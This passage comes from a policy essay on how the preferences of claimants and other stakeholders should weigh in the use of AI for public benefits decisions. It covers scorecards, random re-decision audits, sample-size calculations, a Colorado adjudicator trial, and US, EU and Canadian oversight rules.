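These results are promising, but they don't show that the voting weights were responsible. Choosing recipients at random spread the food even more equally, with a score of 32, so much of the improvement may have come from considering every organisation instead of only the ones staff remembered. The test was also a simulation, and a real recipient might have turned the food down.

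People's answers depended on how they were asked. One staff member focused on travel time when she chose between pairs of recipients, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules. Seeing everyone's priorities had mixed effects. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and learned that some did not. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after discovering that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

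The people who ate the food had no votes, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the charity delivered donations, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Participants gave the charity's staff the most influence, largely because those staff knew the most about the operation. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would object to both choices. They argue that experts should influence a decision by persuading others, because technical knowledge doesn't give someone a right to represent other people's interests. By the same reasoning, caseworkers in a benefits office would get a full hearing but no extra votes.

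A tool that later came out of the research partnership is simpler. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes a ranked list that moves organisations up if they are close to the donor or haven't received food for a while. It doesn't mention votes or group weights. The tool leaves out local food insecurity because the data has geographical gaps. In the study, the charity's staff had given the most weight to distance and time since the last donation, so the priorities in use may be closer to the staff's than to the whole group's.

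### Who measures the stakes

Weighting by stakes gives power to whoever measures them. A department that wants a faster system could decide that a wrongful refusal is minor because claimants can appeal. An advocacy group could make the opposite mistake and treat every refusal as a disaster. Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that their principle isn't a ready-made method and that measuring stakes requires a view of social justice, on which people disagree.

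Rough measurements may be enough. An office could publish what share of a typical claimant's income comes from the benefit and how long it takes to correct a wrongful refusal. Critics could then challenge specific figures instead of a general impression of who matters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also say that people should measure stakes separately for each pair of options. A claimant has a large stake in a choice between systems with different error rates, but perhaps almost none in a choice between two equally accurate suppliers.

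The result also depends on when the office measures the stakes. Before anyone applies for a benefit, every future applicant has the same good chance of quicker payment under the 40%-faster system and the same small extra chance of a wrongful refusal. Some might reasonably accept that risk. Afterwards, 670 people have waited 16 fewer working days and 30 have lost income they may never recover. An office that measures stakes only beforehand will miss the large losses to those 30 people.

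### Taxpayers and future claimants

Taxpayers have a legitimate stake because they pay for the system, and weighting by stakes takes it into account. If a tool saves £600,000 and there are 30 million taxpayers, each saves two pence, and together their savings count for £600,000. The weighting prevents 30 million people with two pence each at stake from outvoting a few thousand claimants.

Future claimants are harder to include because nobody knows who they are. A new tool for deciding claims mostly affects people who haven't applied yet, while the claimants in Dong and colleagues' studies were already receiving benefits. Current claimants have been through the process, so they are probably the best available guide to what new applicants will want. But they no longer face the decision themselves, while some non-claimants eventually will.

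Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that trustees should represent people who can't take part, and that the whole electorate could be the trustee for future generations. This is another reason to give non-claimants some say, but it is less convincing for benefits, because the non-claimants in the experiments misjudged what claimants wanted. A panel of recent applicants, including some whom the office refused, would be better placed to speak for future applicants.

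### Preferences lowered by bad experience

People who expect bad treatment may ask for little. A claimant who has always waited months might not mind another month, and someone officials have never listened to might not think to ask for a hearing. Giving such people more weight could help preserve the service that lowered their expectations. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call such preferences "particularly difficult" and give the example of women who support decisions that confirm their subordinate position.

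This could partly explain why claimants in the conjoint experiment gave speed about half the weight that non-claimants did. They may have grown used to waiting, or doubted that decisions would get faster. But this is a guess, and an office that dismissed their answers as the product of low expectations would be replacing their judgement with its own.

Collecting evidence of harm alongside preferences is safer than collecting preferences alone. If claimants say they don't mind waiting but many fall behind on rent while they wait, the office has reason to ask more questions. The office can also show people what a better service looks like before asking them to choose.

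When people choose between fixed options, no set of weights can add one that nobody offered, such as hiring more staff. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* argues, using the example of software that assigns students to schools, that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice.

### Whether elected governments should decide

Someone could object that weighting is the job of elected governments. Voters can remove a minister, but not a consultation panel or a researcher who chose an exponent. Elected politicians also have to balance spending on benefits against spending on schools and hospitals, whose users have stakes too.

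This is a good argument for letting politicians make the final decision, but a weaker one for relying on elections to reveal what people value. Voters choose between parties every few years, and are unlikely to be thinking about false rejection rates when they do. Claimants are also a minority. Dong and colleagues warn that welfare AI could end up following the preferences of the largest and least vulnerable group, while the people it affects most go unheard.

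Open consultations don't reliably give more weight to people with more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that a minority with high stakes can win a simple vote if enough of the majority stay at home, so differences in turnout can provide some of the weighting. But if claimants are 20% of the population, they would outnumber other participants only if they were more than four times as likely to take part. If they are less likely than others to take part, the consultation gives them less weight than counting everyone equally would.

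Ministers should therefore choose the weights, and do so publicly. A department could report whether a proposed system passes with equal weights, and how much extra weight for claimants would reverse the result. If a minister then approves a system that fails when claimants count twice as much as non-claimants, Parliament and the public can ask why.

### Whether an entitlement can be traded for speed

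Weights may be the wrong tool when the law already says who should receive a benefit. The legislature weighed claimants' interests against taxpayers' when it set the rules, and an office that accepts more false rejections to save staff costs is reweighing them without the authority. A person who meets the conditions has a claim on the state, and that claim is no weaker because refusing it would save other people money.

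Trading accuracy for speed is more complicated, because a late payment, like a wrongful refusal, keeps people from what the law grants them. This makes it easier to defend than trading accuracy for lower staff costs, but the 670 people who are paid sooner can't consent on behalf of the 30 who are wrongly refused.

An office can realistically guarantee that someone will consider the evidence, explain refusals and correct errors quickly, though it can't guarantee that every decision will be correct. Under this standard, it could adopt a faster method that makes slightly more mistakes, but only if the people it wrongly refuses can get their money without a long appeal. Robodebt would have failed this standard whatever its savings, because the department demanded money without establishing that people owed it.

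Some offices could avoid much of the trade-off by letting software approve clear claims and leaving every refusal to an official. Most people with straightforward claims would get their money sooner, and the software could not wrongly refuse anyone. Taxpayers would pay for any mistaken approvals, and people with complicated claims might wait as long as they do now.

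## Turning stated values into measures that affect deployment

A benefits department can consult claimants, publish how much weight it gives their answers, and still manage the service by processing time because that is the only figure managers must act on. Claimants' answers affect how an AI tool is used only if someone turns them into measures, decides what results are unacceptable, and makes a named official responsible for acting when those results occur.

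### A scorecard for a benefits office

Suppose claimants tell an office that they want a quick answer, the right answer, the same treatment as everyone else, reasons they can understand, and someone to consider their evidence. The office could use this scorecard for an AI tool that helps staff decide claims.

| Value | Measure | Data source | Threshold | Who must act, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
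| A quick answer | Days from claim to final outcome, including any successful challenge | Case records | The slowest tenth of claimants wait longer than before | Service manager moves staff to the oldest claims |
| The right answer | False rejections as a share of all claims | Staff re-decide a random sample of refusals | 2 percentage points above claims decided without the tool | Head of the agency pauses the tool |
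| Equal treatment | False rejections by group, such as language or disability | The same audit, with extra cases from small groups | A gap of 5 points that is wider than without the tool | Head of the agency stops using the tool for that group |
| Understandable reasons | Share of refused people who can say why they lost and how to challenge it | Short interviews after the letter arrives | Below 80% | Head of communications rewrites the letter, and the office extends the deadline to appeal |
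| Being heard | Share who say someone considered their evidence, with winners and losers separate | Survey by an outside body | A fall of 5 points among people who lost | Head of operations reviews cases with claimants and changes the process |

These thresholds are illustrative, but claimants' answers can help set them. In the American conjoint experiment on benefit decisions, both claimants and non-claimants leaned against systems with 20% more false rejections, even if the wait was half as long. For an office that wrongly refuses 10% of claims, a 20% increase is 2 percentage points. The office should set its thresholds before it introduces the tool, because afterwards it will be tempting to call a rise of 2.3 points tolerable.

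Counting the days until the final outcome, including appeals, stops a quick but wrong refusal from looking like good service. The case of John Cordle, a Navy veteran who was denied three times before winning, would count as one wait of more than three years. But appeals can take over a year, so managers also need to track ordinary processing time to spot delays early.

### Re-deciding a random sample

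In a re-decision audit, experienced staff re-decide a random sample of refused claims without seeing the original decision or knowing whether the caseworker used the tool. They need the original evidence, not an AI summary, and should contact the claimant if something seems missing. Otherwise the audit will miss claims that were refused because nobody asked for a document.

Reviewers make mistakes too, so a second reviewer should decide some of the same claims, and a panel should settle disagreements. If two reviewers disagree about 8 in every 100 claims, the office can't treat every reversed decision as a clear error.

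In American unemployment insurance, federal and state teams already review a random sample of eligibility decisions every quarter, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). An audit should record wrong results and faulty procedures separately, because only the count of wrong results shows how many people lost money they were due. The federal figure for denials of food assistance combines the two.

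### Why appeals and trust can mislead

Counting successful appeals costs less than auditing decisions because claimants find the errors themselves, but an office that makes more mistakes can lose fewer appeals. Suppose two offices each refuse 1,000 people. The first wrongly refuses 100, of whom 50 appeal and win. The second wrongly refuses 200, but its letters are so confusing that only 40 of those 200 appeal and win.

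If the second office then improves its letters and half of the wrongly refused people appeal, it will lose 100 appeals without making any more mistakes. A manager with a target for appeals would have a reason to keep the confusing letters. Sargeant similarly points out that the people most likely to be badly served are the least visible in a system's data. Appeals still help show what kinds of mistakes an office makes, but a random audit is a better guide to how many it makes.

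Measures of trust have a similar problem. Suppose an office introduces an AI tool and a friendlier letter in the same month, and the share of claimants who trust its decisions rises from 40% to 50%. The letter alone may have caused the increase. To find out, the office could randomly assign claims to the old or new letter, and separately to staff with or without the tool. If trust is 50% with the new letter and 40% with the old one, whether or not staff used the tool, the letter caused the increase. A friendlier letter is worth having, but if the office makes as many mistakes as before, greater trust may lead people to accept refusals they should challenge.

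### A trial in Colorado

Magesh and colleagues tested an AI tool with Colorado's labour department. Adjudicators of unemployment claims often have to send follow-up questions to the worker or the former employer. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. They produced 788 drafts, and six reviewers compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

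All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. Reviewers liked drafts written with the tool about as much as those written without it.

An agency that compared the AI's work only with its old records would have judged the AI more favorably. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questions staff had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred what adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had more time than usual, or taken more care because they were in a trial. A scorecard therefore needs to compare claims decided with the tool to claims decided without it in the same period.

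Some staff may also benefit in a way the average doesn't show. For the two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics, reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. Two people are too few to confirm this, but testing the tool next with new staff would make sense.

The trial measured the quality of the questions but not whether claimants got the right decision. Staff with the tool also asked slightly more questions, 4.3 on average compared with 3.8. This could spare claimants a second round of questions or just give them more to answer.

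### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an office wants to know whether its tool has raised false rejections from 10% of claims to 12%. The approximate number of claims it needs in each group, with and without the tool, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.12. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, which is the share of tests in which a tool with no effect would appear to have one. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many claims.

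The result is 7.85 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,840 claims per group.

| False rejections rise from 10% to | Claims needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 11% | 14,750 |
| 12% | 3,840 |
| 15% | 680 |
| 20% | 200 |

A pilot with 300 claims in each group would detect the rise to 12% only about one time in eight. The quality check in the asylum summariser pilot had a similar weakness. A result of "no significant difference" from such a pilot is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

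The office could instead require evidence that any rise is smaller than 2 points, by checking that the whole margin of error lies below that level. If the tool makes no difference, it would have an 80% chance of passing with about 3,530 claims in each group. This sample is only slightly smaller, but a small, inconclusive pilot would no longer count in the tool's favour.

### Getting enough cases

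Reviewers only need to re-decide the refused claims, because an approved claim can't be a false rejection. If each group has 3,840 claims and the office refuses 30% without the tool and 32% with it, that is about 2,380 claims across both groups.

A staged rollout can supply the claims. The office might use the tool on a randomly chosen tenth of claims, then a quarter, then half, expanding only if the audit results so far are acceptable. Magesh and colleagues also recommend gradual introduction with continuous evaluation instead of a single decision to deploy or not. However, repeated checks raise the overall risk of a false alarm, to about 14% for five checks at the 5% level, so the early checks need a stricter standard.

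Claims decided by the same caseworker also tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of claims decided by different caseworkers. If the office audits 50 claims from each caseworker, even a correlation of 0.02 between claims from the same caseworker nearly doubles the number of claims it needs to audit. Having every caseworker work both with and without the tool, as in Colorado, reduces this problem.

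Smaller offices can pool their audits. If 16 offices each contribute 240 claims to each group in a quarter, they have the 3,840 per group that they need. One office alone would take four years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Pooling works only if the offices use the same tool and the same definition of an error, and the pooled results can hide a problem at a single office.

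Changes are hardest to detect in small groups of claimants. If speakers of rarer languages file 5% of claims, an office would need about 77,000 claims in each comparison group to detect a 2-point rise among them. Detecting a 5-point gap between them and other claimants (15% against 10%) takes about 680 claims from each, which the office could obtain by deliberately auditing more of the rarer-language cases.

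### What the United States requires

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. The memorandum applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI used for decisions on federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact, whether or not a human oversees those decisions.

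Agencies had a year to document seven minimum practices for such AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, human review and appeals, and feedback from users and the public. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it.

The feedback requirement is weak. Agencies must give users and the public a way to comment "where appropriate" and use what they learn to inform decisions. OMB recommends methods such as public hearings and customer surveys but doesn't require any of them. An agency could probably comply with a web form that most people whose claims were denied never see.

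The minimum practices have several exceptions and limits. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations, though the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. Pilots of limited size and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although harm is hardest to detect in small pilots. The definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by humans, so a US system like Robodebt might not be covered. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, not the states that run unemployment insurance.

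OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) makes high-impact uses harder to overlook by requiring agencies to report each one individually, even if it relies on ordinary commercial software.

### What the European Union requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess how most high-risk AI systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. High-risk systems include those that help decide who is eligible for essential benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee the system, and what the body will do if the risks materialise. The body must send the results to a regulator, but the article doesn't require it to wait for approval.

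It also doesn't require anyone to ask affected people. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says only that deployers "could involve" those people's representatives where appropriate.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days before, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. So as of December 2026, no public body has to complete an Article 27 assessment yet. Systems already in use by 2 December 2027 will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendments left the Act's core obligations intact.

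One of the amendments could help with the scorecard because it now lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases and other data wouldn't be enough. The law sets strict safeguards and doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

### What Canada requires

Canadian federal departments must complete and publish an impact assessment before using an automated decision system. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) lists this requirement among the rules in force. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the rules apply even when an official makes the final decision. The rules also cover systems based on fixed rules, so a Canadian federal system like Australia's Robodebt would need an assessment.

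The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 60 of those 75 points can take 15% off its risk score. Only four of the 41 questions, worth 10 points, are about consultation. A department could therefore consult nobody and still get the full reduction by earning at least 60 of the other 65 points.

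That reduction can lower a system's impact level. A system with 90 risk points is at 53% of the maximum, which makes it "high impact", or Level III. The 15% reduction brings it down to 45%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official and a human must make the final decision, but neither requirement applies at Level II.

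| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must deployers ask affected people? | What can stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | In force | They must offer a way to comment, "where appropriate" | Failure to follow the minimum practices, unless waived |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Applies from December 2027 | No | Nothing in the article itself, though regulators have other powers |
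| Canada's directive and assessment | In force | No, but the assessment asks about consultation | Refusal of approval at Levels III and IV |

None of these rules requires officials to stop a deployment when affected people object. Officials may take objections into account, but they can also record them and go ahead, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. A department that wants claimants' answers to count for more can write its own thresholds into these assessments. M-25-21 already calls for metrics that compare the AI with the existing process, and Article 27 calls for a description of what the deployer will do if something goes wrong.

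### The cost of checking

If each of the 2,380 re-decisions takes an hour, the audit needs 2,380 hours of experienced staff time. A tool that saves 20 minutes per claim saves about 33,000 hours over 100,000 claims, so the audit would use about 7% of that time. In an office with 5,000 claims a year, the audit would take more staff time than the tool saves in a year, which is a strong reason to pool audits.

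The audit also takes hours from the staff an office can least spare. Colorado generally drew its adjudicators from staff working on live cases, and its backlog limited how many could take part. Some of the burden falls on claimants waiting for decisions, but skipping the audit harms people who are wrongly refused and never find out.

### Gaming the new measures

Goodhart's law applies to a scorecard as much as to processing time. An office could lower its false rejection rate by recording doubtful refusals as "withdrawn" or "incomplete", so auditors should sample from all claims that closed without payment. It could close the gap between groups by making more mistakes in the better-treated group, so the scorecard also limits the overall false rejection rate. It could also improve its fairness rating by surveying people before they learn the result.

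For Canada's assessment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, a department can therefore appear safer by not finding out the answer. A better rule would have departments choose the highest-risk option until they have evidence for a lower one.

Figures are harder to game if the people who choose the sample and run the survey don't report to the manager whose results they affect. Publishing the number of claims in each category also lets outsiders notice if withdrawals suddenly double. These steps don't make gaming impossible, but they may make it harder than improving the service.

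### A few firm standards

A long list of requirements covers more of what people value, and different services need different checks. But when a form adds up more than 100 answers, as Canada's does, good paperwork can offset a serious weakness in the total score. Long lists are also hard to follow. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that agencies and vendors can struggle with the layers of American guidance on AI, especially in working out at what stage of a purchase to assess risks.

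M-25-21 is shorter and has a real penalty, but its minimum practices mostly concern procedure. An agency could test, monitor and train as required and still keep a tool that wrongly refuses more people, so at least one minimum standard should be about results.

For a benefits service, I would make continued use of the tool depend on three measures: an independent random audit of refusals with published results, a limit on how far the tool may raise false rejections overall or for any group, and a prompt human review for everyone refused. The office can use the other measures to find and fix problems, but missing one of them would not by itself stop the tool.

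A fixed limit on the error rate could block a tool that is better than a slow and careless existing service. The scorecard therefore compares claims handled with the tool to claims that staff decide without it in the same period. Ministers should set the limit along with the other weights, because it implies a weight for claimants' losses.

A limit also has little effect if the office can no longer work without the tool. Sargeant recommends making the ability to change provider a condition of purchase. The office could also continue to decide a random tenth of claims without AI after the rollout. This would keep staff in practice and give the auditors a permanent comparison group, though those claimants might wait longer if the tool saves time.
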